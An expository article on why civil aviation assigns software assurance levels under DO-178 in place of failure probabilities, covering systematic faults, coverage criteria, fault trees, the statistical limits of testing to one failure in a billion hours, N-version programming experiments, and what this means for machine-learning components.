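# Assurance levels in place of failure probabilities: the software precedent and machine learning

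## Failure probabilities and assurance levels

An assurance level is a grade that safety engineers give to a piece of software according to how much harm its failure could do. The grade determines how rigorously the software must be developed and checked, and it is used in place of a failure probability. For valves, pumps and relays, engineers estimate how often each part fails and combine the estimates into a figure for the whole machine. Since the 1980s, civil aviation has declined to do this for software, and other industries have partly followed. Developers and regulators must now choose between the two approaches for components that learn their behaviour from data.

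### Random and systematic failure

A motor-operated valve in a nuclear power plant ages, its parts wear, and one day it does not open. Nobody can name the day for any one valve, but US plants have thousands of similar ones and log what happens to them. Ma (2023), in *Enhanced Component Performance Study*, counted 686 failures to open or close in 958,420 attempts between 1998 and 2022, among valves that operate at most 20 times a year. That is about one failure in 1,400 attempts. The most common group of causes was trouble inside the component, including ageing and wear. Failures of this sort are random failures: they come from wear, breakage or outside disturbance, and engineers can estimate their rate from many like parts. (Human mistakes in maintenance and procedure came second in Ma's data, so even this count mixes wear with other things.)

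A software error behaves differently. Each Boeing 787 has four main generator control units, and their software contained a counter that overflowed after 248 days of continuous power, which put the unit into a failsafe mode. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explained in the Federal Register (2015) that if mechanics had powered up all four units at the same time, all four would shut down together and the aircraft would lose its alternating current, whatever the phase of flight. Boeing had found the fault in laboratory testing. The FAA first ordered airlines to switch the power off at least every 120 days, and *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced that routine with new software.

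This is a systematic failure, meaning that it results from a mistake in requirements, design, code or training that is present in every copy. Four units protect well against wear, because separate units seldom wear out in the same hour, but they gave no protection against the counter, and a fifth unit with the same software would not have helped. Hardware can also contain such mistakes, so *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) groups hardware design faults with software errors. A *proven-in-use* argument is one based on a component's past service.

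### How a fixed fault produces a rate

Engineers express the frequency of failure in two ways. A failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour of operation. A probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that a protection system fails to act when needed. *Probabilistic Model-Based Safety Analysis* (2010) gives the usual rule of thumb, which is to use a failure rate for a sensor that works all the time and a pfd for a mechanical device activated at a distinct moment. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) quotes typical requirements of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour for aircraft flight control and a pfd of 10⁻³ for the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain.

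People long disputed whether software can have either figure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli state the case against, which is that software does not wear out, that its faults are there from the first day, and that a program either meets its specification or does not. A veteran of the field recalls in *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019) that gaining acceptance was the hardest part at the start, since contractors maintained that their software did not fail.

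Littlewood points out that "systematic" describes how a fault turns into a failure. If a program fails once on some input, it will fail on that input every time until someone removes the fault. But such inputs arrive by chance, so failures in service come at unpredictable moments and with some average frequency, much as they do for the valve. Butler and Finelli also accept this.

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) formally defines a program's reliability as the total probability, in use, of the inputs on which it gives the right output. The probability of failure is the remainder. The paper's example is a small safety monitor that reads whole numbers, with small numbers far more common than large ones. The monitor contains a fault that can cause a failure only when the input is 50 or more. Under the assumed distribution, such inputs make up about 0.57% of the total,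 so the fault adds at most that much to the probability of failure. If every number from 0 to 99 were equally likely, half of all inputs would reach the faulty branch, even with the same code.

Engineers call the distribution of inputs and conditions that a system encounters in use its operational profile. The idea goes back to the reliability engineer John Musa. *Software Safety Demonstration and Idemnification* (2015) recounts that he described a program as a set of types of run, each with a probability of occurring. A program therefore has a reliability only in a given environment, and Littlewood warns that a figure from one environment does not carry over to another.

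Going from failures per input to failures over time takes one formula. If a program handles K inputs per unit of time and fails on each with probability p, Butler and Finelli give the chance of at least one failure by time t as

1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), which is very nearly 1 − e^(−Kpt).

A flight control program that reads ten inputs a second handles 360,000 of them in a ten-hour flight. For the chance of failure on that flight to be no more than 10⁻⁹, the chance of failure on each input, p, must be no more than about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

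Faults also differ enormously in how often they cause failures, so a program can contain many faults and still fail rarely. Littlewood reproduces figures that E. N. Adams compiled in 1984 from problem reports on large IBM systems. About a third of the faults in each product would each surface only about once in 5,000 years of running. The most troublesome class, around 1% of the faults or fewer, surfaced about every 19 months.

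Some engineers reject the whole approach. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object that the usual models assume the same chance of failure at every run, whereas most software keeps information from earlier runs that affects later ones. A program with a 16-bit counter may work 65,535 times and then be certain to fail on the next run. A program that mishandles leap days, started on 1 March 2016, would have run for 35,040 hours without failing by 28 February 2020 and failed the next day. The 787's counter had a real fault of this type.

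The objection is sound against the simple formula, and Butler and Finelli themselves remark that estimation becomes even harder if p changes over time. But the shutdowns would still occur at some rate across a large fleet, because how long an airline leaves a 787 powered up depends on its schedules and maintenance. The counter only prevents testers from inferring the failure rate in long runs from short ones. A million hours of operation gathered in week-long stretches, with the power off in between, would contain no failures of this kind. To estimate the rate properly, testers would have to sample whole operating histories, which takes far more testing than sampling single inputs.

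### Confidence

An estimated failure rate can be wrong. Suppose a program is allowed to fail on at most one run in 1,000, and testers see three failures in 1,000 runs. A program that just meets the limit would fail three or more times in about one such test in twelve, so the result is only weak evidence that the program exceeds the limit. Three thousand failures in a million runs would show that it does, although the estimated rate, 0.003, is the same. For this reason, Ray and Thakkar insist on an interval with a stated confidence rather than a single figure.

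Confidence is how strongly the evidence supports a claimed failure rate. Sampling error lowers it, and so does the possibility that the test inputs did not match real use or that a tester overlooked a failure. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, separate uncertainty about the world, such as when the next bad input will arrive, from uncertainty about the assessment, such as whether the evidence and assumptions behind the number are sound. They propose expressing both as probabilities, the second as a degree of belief.

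Their mathematics shows how quickly the second kind can outweigh the first. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system's pfd is below 10⁻³ and claims nothing more. In the worst case consistent with this belief, the pfd is 10⁻³ with probability 0.99 and 1 with probability 0.01. The chance of failure on the next demand is then about 0.011, eleven times the claimed figure, and nearly all of it comes from the expert's 1% of doubt. Less extreme assumptions still have a marked effect. With a skewed but ordinary-looking distribution of belief, an assessor may think 0.003 the most likely pfd and be only 67% sure that it is below 0.01. The mean is then about 0.01, more than three times the most likely value.

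A claim of "one failure in a thousand demands" is incomplete unless it also states how much confidence in that figure is justified. A low failure probability held with little confidence may be worth less than a higher one held with strong confidence.

### Bounds and levels

A regulator can write a safety requirement as a maximum number of failures per hour or per demand. The developer can then choose how to meet it, and experience in service can disprove the claim that the system does. It is difficult to show before service that the system will meet the requirement, because the amount of failure-free testing needed is inversely proportional to the permitted failure rate.

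A regulator can instead prescribe an assurance level. Engineers assign the level according to the worst effect a failure could have, and each level sets activities or objectives for development and checking. DO-178, the guidance for airborne software, has five levels. The industrial standard IEC 61508 has four and combines both approaches, attaching a numerical band to the safety function and recommended techniques to its software. An auditor can verify before the first flight that the developers did the required work, but cannot derive a failure frequency from it. DO-178C, the current edition of the aviation guidance, states that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software" (quoted by Daniels and Tudor).

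Littlewood thinks the gap is serious. There is little data on how reliable the software from any given development process has been, and even good data would give only an average, so the next product could be more or less reliable than that. Engineers largely avoid the problem. According to *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, they normally assume that once a component has been through the process in a functional safety standard, its systematic failures are negligible compared with its random ones. In effect, they leave software out of the calculation, and the system's calculated failure rate is that of its hardware.

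### The target for a system and the target for a component

Much confusion in this field comes from applying a failure rate to the wrong thing, and the best example is the figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reconstructs where it comes from. Regulators want no catastrophic failure in the whole operating life of all aircraft of one type. A modern type makes 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each, so the critical failure rate must be no more than about 10⁻⁹ per hour. This system target limits how often an aircraft may suffer a catastrophe, but does not by itself set a limit for any particular sensor or computer.

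A component's target can be derived only after someone has worked out how the design divides the required reliability among components. Two channels that each fail on one demand in a thousand will fail together on one in a million if their failures are independent. Failures from wear may be close to independent. Two copies of one program fail on the same inputs, so the pair is no more reliable than one copy. Separately written programs do improve on a single one, but Littlewood reports from experiments that they fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everybody.

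A design can also compensate for a weak component. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding an unreliable part with simpler, conventionally engineered guards that check its behaviour while it runs, so that a strong claim about the whole system needs only a weak assumption about the part. Conversely, components that each meet their specifications can interact in a way nobody foresaw and cause the system to fail.

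When someone cites "10⁻⁹" in an argument about software or AI, it therefore matters what the target applies to. In aviation it applies to the failure condition, meaning the loss or malfunction of an aircraft function, and the software that contributes to that condition gets an assurance level instead. An objection that no program could demonstrate 10⁻⁹ may be true and still address a requirement that nobody imposed on the program.

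### Learned components

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules, such as a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image. During training, an algorithm adjusts many numerical weights until the outputs match a set of examples. If the engineers then freeze the weights, the installed program is deterministic, and the same image gives the same answer each time and in every copy. If a model uses random numbers, the random seed can be treated as another input, as Ray and Thakkar do for ordinary randomised programs. The errors of a learned component are therefore systematic, for the same reason that the 787's were.

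Machine learning errors can be far more frequent, though. Running a program and waiting won't reveal one of Adams's 5,000-year faults, but a hypothetical network that misreads one image in a hundred will make about a hundred errors on a test set of 10,000. Bloomfield and Rushby judge current AI and machine learning unreliable enough to be a significant source of component failure in the systems that use them. Errors this common are easy to count, and the count gives a usable probability of failure as long as the test images resemble those the network will process in operation.

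A reviewer can trace a line of ordinary code back to the requirement it serves, and much of what a high assurance level requires depends on somebody understanding the design in that way. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that this is not feasible at present for machine learning, because training develops the behaviour by experiment on a limited set of examples and leaves the inner workings opaque. An error in a trained component has no single wrong line to correct, and retraining to fix it may cause other errors.

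The aviation industry adopted assurance levels for software because it had no failure probabilities for software that it could trust. Engineers can often estimate a failure probability for a learned component, though seldom one low enough for a critical function, and they have much less of the understanding that assurance levels rely on. Is the treatment of software a good model for learned components?

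## Civil aviation: software levels under DO-178

In the early decades of aviation, regulators did not assign probabilities to aircraft system failures. They relied on the fail-safe principle, under which designers assume that any single part will fail during a flight, however reliable it is, and show that the aircraft will survive. That principle still comes before any calculation. The FAA's current advisory circular on the subject, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes one acceptable way to meet a regulation. Under it, manufacturers may not use probabilities to argue that a single failure can be ignored.

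Regulators later introduced probabilities for combinations of failures, as designers added more functions that safe flight depends on. They chose another method for the software in those systems.

### Where 10⁻⁹ per hour came from

The figure dates back to Concorde. According to the FAA, British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that a tenth of them resulted from the design of aircraft systems. They reasoned that severe accidents from this cause should occur less than once in ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. This limit applied to all of an aircraft's catastrophic failure conditions together.

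To check a design against that budget, somebody had to analyse every catastrophic failure condition and add up the results, which the regulators found onerous and somewhat impractical. In the general British requirements that followed, they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 such conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

All of the inputs were rough. An aircraft with 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at its limit, would exceed the original budget threefold. The regulators also did not take the figure from the measured reliability of any component. Bloomfield and Rushby's derivation from the life of a whole fleet gives the same figure and matches what the FAA means by "extremely improbable".

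The FAA adopted the substance of the British guidance in *System Design Analysis* (1982), its first circular to attach probabilities to system failures. It has never treated the calculated probability as sufficient. A result of 10⁻⁹ does not satisfy the FAA if experience indicates that the failure condition can occur, and the agency tells engineers to apply the figure only to "statistically controllable" contributors. Because component failure data are imprecise, it may accept a result within a factor of three of the limit. The agency keeps the Concorde values because it considers the safety achieved in service with them, together with fail-safe design, acceptable.

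### Why software got no number

RTCA, a US non-profit that publishes aviation standards, issued the first DO-178 in 1982, the same year as the FAA's first circular. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same guidance under the name ED-12. DO-178 classified software as critical, essential or non-essential. DO-178A followed in March 1985 with levels numbered 1 to 3, and in August 1986 the FAA accepted it as a way of assessing airborne software.

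The FAA explained the separate treatment in *System Design and Analysis* (1988), which replaced the 1982 circular. It wrote that the new document's methods for showing compliance did not generally apply directly to software, because it was "not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors, if any" that might remain after design, development and test. It also told engineers to disregard the complexity of the software when judging whether a system was complex, since they would assess and control the software by other means.

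Taken literally, this explanation does not justify its conclusion. It concerns the number of errors left in a program, which Adams found in IBM data to be a poor guide to the failure rate. Engineers who don't know how many errors a program contains can still estimate its failure rate by running it for long enough under realistic conditions. Butler and Finelli give a better reason for refusing to assign a failure probability, which is that measuring rates near 10⁻⁹ this way would take too long to be practical.

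In the 2024 circular, the FAA instead bases its case for development assurance on the limits of testing. Engineers can sometimes test a simple system exhaustively. For a system that performs complex functions, exhaustive testing may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the system's states, or impractical, because it would require too many tests. Manufacturers may then use development assurance, which the agency defines as planned and systematic actions to substantiate, "to an adequate level of confidence", that developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. The definition does not include a rate of failures per hour.

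Safety analyses assign no probability to crew errors, just as they assign none to software failures. In 1988 the FAA considered it infeasible to assess the probability of crew errors quantitatively, and in 2024 it took the same view of crew and maintenance errors. If engineers judge that a crew would recognise a warning and could respond without an excessive workload, the analysis may treat the response as successful. The calculation then assumes that the pilot always acts correctly, as well as that the software never fails. The assumption about pilots has drawn closer scrutiny since the two 737 MAX crashes, and in 2020 Congress instructed the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilot response times.

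The FAA seems never to have put a failure rate on software in its general guidance, so its refusal to do so does not appear to have ended an established practice. It had only begun to assign probabilities to system failures in 1982, the year the first DO-178 appeared. An FAA research report on the use of service history also describes rigorous design assurance during development as the historical basis for trusting airborne software. An authority may still have accepted a failure rate for a particular program in an earlier certification.

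RTCA revised the guidance twice more. DO-178B (1992) introduced the five levels A to E. DO-178C (December 2011) kept them and came with supplements on newer techniques, such as formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check software. DO-178C also explains why RTCA offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development data such as the rate at which testers find defects. In a passage that Daniels and Tudor quote, RTCA wrote that the methods then available "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed", wording that does not rule out a better method.

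Aircraft still use software developed under earlier versions of DO-178, so manufacturers need to know how the old levels relate to the current ones. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) allows software developed to Level 2 of DO-178A to be used where a new installation requires Level B, C or D, but not Level A. Software graded essential under the original DO-178 counts as Level B if the authority previously accepted it as such. The conversion compares development standards and doesn't require anyone to estimate a failure rate.

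### From failure condition to software level

Suppose a manufacturer is designing an airliner whose elevators, the surfaces that pitch the nose up and down, move only on electronic command. The engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment. They list the functions that the aircraft and its systems must perform, then consider what would happen if each one were lost or went wrong in every phase of flight.

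Safety engineers grade each failure condition by its worst effect. The FAA defines a catastrophic condition as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Loss of all elevator control, for example, would be catastrophic. A hazardous condition may seriously injure or kill a small number of people other than the flight crew, or overload the crew so badly that they cannot be relied on to do their jobs. A major condition significantly reduces safety margins or increases the crew's workload, and a minor one does so only slightly.

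Grading failures requires judgement about the whole aircraft. Two malfunctions that are tolerable separately may be dangerous together, while a second system that does the same job can make the loss of the first less severe. The failures of complex software need not be hard to classify. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in wind. Its software may be intricate, but its failures fall into three types: false alerts, misleading information and loss of the ability to predict.

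Engineers derive two separate requirements from the grade of the failure condition, a limit on its average probability per flight hour and a development assurance level for the function. They then pass this level down to the software and electronic hardware that carry out the function. The FAA recognises ARP4754, guidelines from the engineering society SAE International, for allocating these levels.

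| Worst failure condition | Limit for that condition, per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C | Objectives needing independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 | 5 |
| Minor | 10⁻³ (no calculation required) | D | 26 | 2 |
| No safety effect | none | E | 0 | 0 |

In the simplest case, software takes the level of the worst failure condition to which it can contribute, so the elevator software is Level A. ARP4754, as revised in 2010, allows lower levels when a catastrophe would require errors in two independently developed parts. The manufacturer may then develop one part to Level A and the other to at least Level C, or both to Level B. Two computers running copies of the same program do not count as independently developed parts.

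### What the objectives require

An objective in DO-178C is a result that the developers must achieve. The document also describes activities for achieving it and the evidence that should exist afterwards. The FAA expects a manufacturer to satisfy every objective for the assigned level, so excellent testing cannot make up for a missing design review. The circular is voluntary, but a manufacturer that chooses to use it must follow it in all applicable respects.

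Much of the work consists of linking requirements, code and tests. Developers write the system's requirements, refine them into detailed software requirements, and write code to meet those. They then record which code meets each requirement and which test checks it. Reviewers can follow these links in either direction. Code that no requirement calls for may do something nobody intended, so if reviewers find any, the developers must remove it or add a requirement that justifies it.

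Independence means that someone other than the author checks the work, although a suitable tool can sometimes replace that person. The number of objectives that require independence grows faster than the total number of objectives. Level B has seven more objectives than Level C, but requires independence for thirteen more. Level A has two more objectives than Level B, but requires independence for twelve more.

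The two extra objectives at Level A both concern structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Testers write tests from the requirements, run them, and look for code that the tests did not reach. A gap may mean that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the code serves no purpose.

At Level C, the tests must execute every statement in the program. At Level B, they must also make every decision evaluate to both true and false. A decision is a whole true-or-false expression, such as one that determines whether a branch is taken. Level A adds *modified condition/decision coverage*, which requires testers to show that each condition within a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself.

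Take a hypothetical program that allows reverse thrust only if the thrust lever is at idle and at least one of the two main landing gear legs carries weight. Four tests achieve the Level A coverage:

| Test | Lever at idle | Left leg loaded | Right leg loaded | Reverse thrust allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

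Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the lever, tests 1 and 3 only in the left leg, and tests 3 and 4 only in the right leg. Each change reverses the result. Three conditions have eight combinations, so using four tests is only a small reduction here. A decision with ten independent conditions has 1,024 combinations but can be covered with eleven tests.

Suppose the programmer mistakenly wrote code that requires weight on both legs. Two tests would satisfy the Level B criterion: one with all three conditions true, and one with only the lever out of position. The faulty program gives the right answer to both. A careful tester would also try a landing on one leg, but Level B coverage would be complete without that test. To satisfy the Level A criterion on the faulty code, testers must include a case in which only one leg carries weight. Under the requirement, reverse thrust should be available in that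 case, but the program blocks it, so the test exposes the mistake.

The other extra objective covers instructions that the compiler adds when it translates source code into machine code, such as a check that a program stays within the bounds of a table. At Level A, engineers must separately verify any added instructions that they cannot trace back to the source code.

Tests that achieve full coverage can still miss errors that depend on what happened earlier in a run. A test that executes the instruction advancing a counter like the 787's satisfies the criterion, however short the run. Coverage also cannot reveal that a requirement is wrong, because testers take their expected results from the requirement. Coverage is even less informative for a neural network, whose behaviour lies mostly in its trained weights, so the drafters of ED-324, a proposed standard for machine learning in aviation,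 have had to look for other evidence.

### A worked fault tree

If two identical computers control the elevators and either is enough to fly the aircraft, the failure condition is the loss of both. To estimate its probability, engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the failure condition and branches down to the combinations of events that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities of two independent events if both must happen, and add them if either would be enough. Adding is accurate so long as the probabilities are small.

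Let each computer's hardware fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and let both computers work at take-off. For a one-hour flight, the chance of losing both is

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰,

or a tenth of the limit. The length of the flight matters. Over ten hours, each computer has a chance of about 10⁻⁴ of failing, and the chance that both do is 10⁻⁸. Dividing by ten hours gives an average of 10⁻⁹ per hour, exactly at the limit.

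A hidden failure could also invalidate the result, because the aircraft might take off with only one computer working. The FAA gives the case of a remaining component that fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. The probability that the hidden failure is already present must then be no more than 10⁻⁴. For hardware like that in the example, this means checking for the hidden failure about every ten flight hours.

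Engineers can defend all of these numbers with data on similar parts. But both computers run the same program, and an error in it could disable them together, so the tree needs another branch beside the pair of hardware failures. If s is the probability per hour that the shared software causes the loss of both computers, the total for a one-hour flight is

10⁻¹⁰ + s.

The analyst has no value for s because the software is assigned a level, Level A, instead of a probability. The calculated total therefore remains 10⁻¹⁰, as it would if s were zero. The FAA's definitions support this omission. Under them, an error may cause a failure and may contribute to a failure condition, but is not itself a failure.

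Suppose instead, as an illustration rather than an estimate for any real program, that s were 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one such failure in about 114 years of continuous running. The total would be 1.0001 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about a thousand times the limit and ten thousand times the figure for hardware alone. Cutting each computer's failure rate to a tenth would reduce the hardware term to 10⁻¹² but leave the total at about 10⁻⁶. With the original hardware, s could be no more than 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ if the total were to stay within 10⁻⁹.

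Adams's figures suggest how demanding that is. Each of his rarest faults surfaced about once in 5,000 years, or roughly 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour. If one such fault disabled both computers, it alone would exceed the whole limit more than twentyfold. Most faults have milder effects, and flight control software goes through much stricter checking than the commercial systems Adams studied, so s may well be far smaller, but this calculation cannot establish that.

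The omission is defensible if engineers state the result correctly. The 10⁻¹⁰ is the probability of losing both computers through random hardware failures, provided that no shared error disables them first. It is not the probability that the elevators stop responding, which also includes s. The FAA requires a separate, largely qualitative analysis of shared errors, and development assurance supplies much of the evidence for it. Regulators disagree about whether that evidence is enough for flight controls. Daniels and Tudor report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency does not consider development assurance alone necessarily sufficient there, and promotes dissimilar software.

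### Levels misread as failure rates

The probabilities in the table of severities above apply to failure conditions, not to the software. Many summaries of DO-178 leave this out and include a table with the same pairs, placing Level A beside 10⁻⁹ per hour, Level B beside 10⁻⁷ and Level C beside 10⁻⁵. Readers conclude that Level A software fails no more than once in a billion hours.

RTCA's DO-178C states that a software level does not imply a failure rate, and adds that safety assessors cannot use reliability rates based on software levels in the way they use hardware failure rates. The numerical bands in IEC 61508 may have encouraged people to expect aviation's levels to correspond to failure rates too.

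The objectives make it implausible to read the software levels as failure probabilities. If that reading were right, Level A software would fail a hundred times less often than Level B software. Level A requires stricter structural coverage than Level B, a check on the code the compiler adds, and twelve more independent checks. These may well find more errors, but nobody has shown that they reduce the failure rate by a factor of a hundred, or by the same factor in every project.

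The allocation rules in ARP4754 are also inconsistent with the misreading of levels as failure probabilities. If Level C meant 10⁻⁵ per hour, the probability of two independently developed Level C parts both failing on a one-hour flight would be 10⁻¹⁰, well below the limit for a catastrophe. ARP4754 does not allow that combination and requires at least one part at Level A or two at Level B, even when the corresponding calculation for hardware would give an acceptable result.

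## Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

Aviation had already graded its software by levels for about ten years when the two papers that engineers usually cite for the case against software failure rates came out in 1993, a year after DO-178B. One is by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, and the other is *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). The papers can therefore justify aviation's choice only in hindsight.

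Both pairs of researchers concluded that nobody can test a program for long enough before it enters service to show that it fails less than once in a billion hours. This led Butler and Finelli to question whether software validation had to be statistical, while Littlewood and Strigini wanted regulators to keep the numerical requirement and admit how little confidence they had that a system met it.

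### How long a failure-free test must last

Suppose that a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). A program that fails at exactly the maximum permitted rate would pass a failure-free test of that length with this probability, and a worse program would pass less often. Testers decide how large a risk of passing a bad program they will accept, call it α, and set e^(−λt) equal to α. Taking logarithms gives the length of the test:

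t = −ln(α) / λ.

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3. If the permitted rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour, the program must run for about 3 × 10⁹ hours, or 342,000 years, without failure. An annex to IEC 61508 lists the same figure, and the same formula gives the test mileage for self-driving cars. Raising the confidence to 99% lengthens the test to 4.6 × 10⁹ hours. Ten thousand copies running continuously would need 34 years to reach 95%, and they would have to run under the conditions of real flights.

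One failure during the test raises the required time from 3 × 10⁹ to about 4.7 × 10⁹ hours, provided the engineers leave the program unchanged. If they repair it, they have a different program and must normally start counting hours again from zero.

The formula requires far less testing for modest targets. Showing a rate of 10⁻⁴ failures per hour with 95% confidence takes 30,000 hours, which a hundred copies running in parallel can complete in under two weeks.

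Butler and Finelli used a stricter requirement than aviation's, a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure over a ten-hour mission, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. They also calculated a slightly different quantity, the expected time until the first failure. For a system that just meets the requirement, this is about 1.14 million years with one unit on test and about 114 years with 10,000. Fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten, and observing one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

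Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer starts with an opinion about the failure rate and revises it as evidence comes in. They considered an observer who starts with no opinion and then sees t₀ hours without a failure. For this observer, the chance that the program survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of surviving 1,000 more and about a 1% chance of failing in the next ten. To have an even chance of surviving a billion hours, it must already have survived a billion. Littlewood and Strigini also considered an observer who needs an even chance of the program surviving a million hours but can test it for only a thousand. That observer must have almost that much confidence before the test begins, because the test adds so little. Strong confidence in flight software therefore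 has to come mainly from sources other than testing.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs infrequently. Testers can skip the waits between inputs, so the length of the test depends on how many inputs the system handles in service and how quickly each one can be run. At ten inputs a second, a system that takes one input a day would need about 1.3 years of testing to meet their requirement, and one that takes an input a month would need 16 days. Flight control software already reads ten or more inputs a second in service, so testers have no idle time to skip. They must also check every answer, which can take longer than computing it.

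### Extrapolating from repairs

Engineers typically test a program by running it until it fails, repairing the fault and running it again, and the failures usually become rarer. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this failure history to estimate the latest version's failure rate. Engineers might hope to use such a curve to claim a very low rate without testing long enough to observe it.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, A1, the proportion of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98% to 0.077% as testers removed the first few bugs. On the fitted curve, each further repair reduced the proportion by a factor of about four. Once 23 bugs are gone, the curve reaches 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, the limit per input already worked out for a ten-hour flight.

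Testers would have to find all 23 bugs before they could repair them. The 23rd would cause a failure about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so at ten inputs a second it would take some 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures assume that a curve fitted to six points holds for another eleven powers of ten, which nobody could check.

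Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns at much lower levels of reliability when they analysed failures recorded during tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so later faults take longer to find and repairing each one improves the program less.

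Most growth models also assume that every repair works. But a faulty repair can introduce a new error, and there is no limit to how much worse it could be than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to become confident in the last repair except to run the program for a long time afterwards without a failure. The formula for a failure-free test gives the required length of that run, so using a growth model saves almost no testing time.

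### Why separate versions do not multiply

If one program cannot be shown to reach 10⁻⁹, perhaps three can reach it together. In *N-version programming*, which dates from 1978, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and a voting mechanism takes the majority answer. Butler and Finelli gave an example in which each of three versions fails on one input in a million and handles one input a second. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two versions fail on the same input is about

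3 × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 3 × 10⁻¹²,

or roughly 10⁻⁸ over an hour. Testers could check the figure for each single version with a few million tests and get the figure for the system by multiplication. If instead all three versions always failed on the same inputs, the chance of failure in an hour would be 0.0036, exactly as for one version alone.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence and first presented their results in 1985. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes how students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a missile defence program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Earlier use of the specification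 had removed most of its ambiguities. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it.

The researchers then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already passed several million tests. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the versions had failed independently, each at its observed rate, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 inputs.

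One of the Virginia versions failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine versions failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same input, since the Irvine version failed on fewer than one input in a thousand.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, a programmer can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, but must allow for both 0 and 180 degrees. More than one student forgot 180. The fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson attributed the mistake to a poor grasp of geometry rather than to the specification.

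Their sample was limited to programs of between 327 and 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees, although the most experienced real-time programmer also made mistakes that others shared. Some proponents of the technique attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson had never claimed that separate versions were useless. In 1997, according to Daniels and Tudor, Les Hatton calculated from the experiment's data that a vote among three versions would fail between five and nine times less often than a single version. That gain is worthwhile, but it would have been several hundredfold if the versions had failed independently.

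The experiment disproves independence for one set of programs, and better programmers might do better. But Butler and Finelli explained why no experiment can establish independence at the level aviation needs. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours. If they actually fail together once in 10⁷ hours, a test lasting a century would most likely record no joint failure, and the testers might conclude that the versions were independent. The rate of joint failures adds in full to the system's failure rate, so showing that it is below 10⁻⁹ per hour requires the same 342,000-year test as before.

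Cost also used to discourage N-version programming. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that large language models have made programs cheap enough to experiment with many versions again. Lower cost does not make the versions' failures independent, and versions from a single model could plausibly share the same errors.

### Keeping the number and admitting the doubt

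Butler and Finelli ended with two choices, neither of which appealed to them. Regulators could lower the reliability requirement to a level that tests can demonstrate, or give up on establishing reliability by experiment. Butler and Finelli added that without experiments at the relevant level, even a choice between separate versions and mathematical proof would have to be made by extrapolation or non-experimental reasoning.

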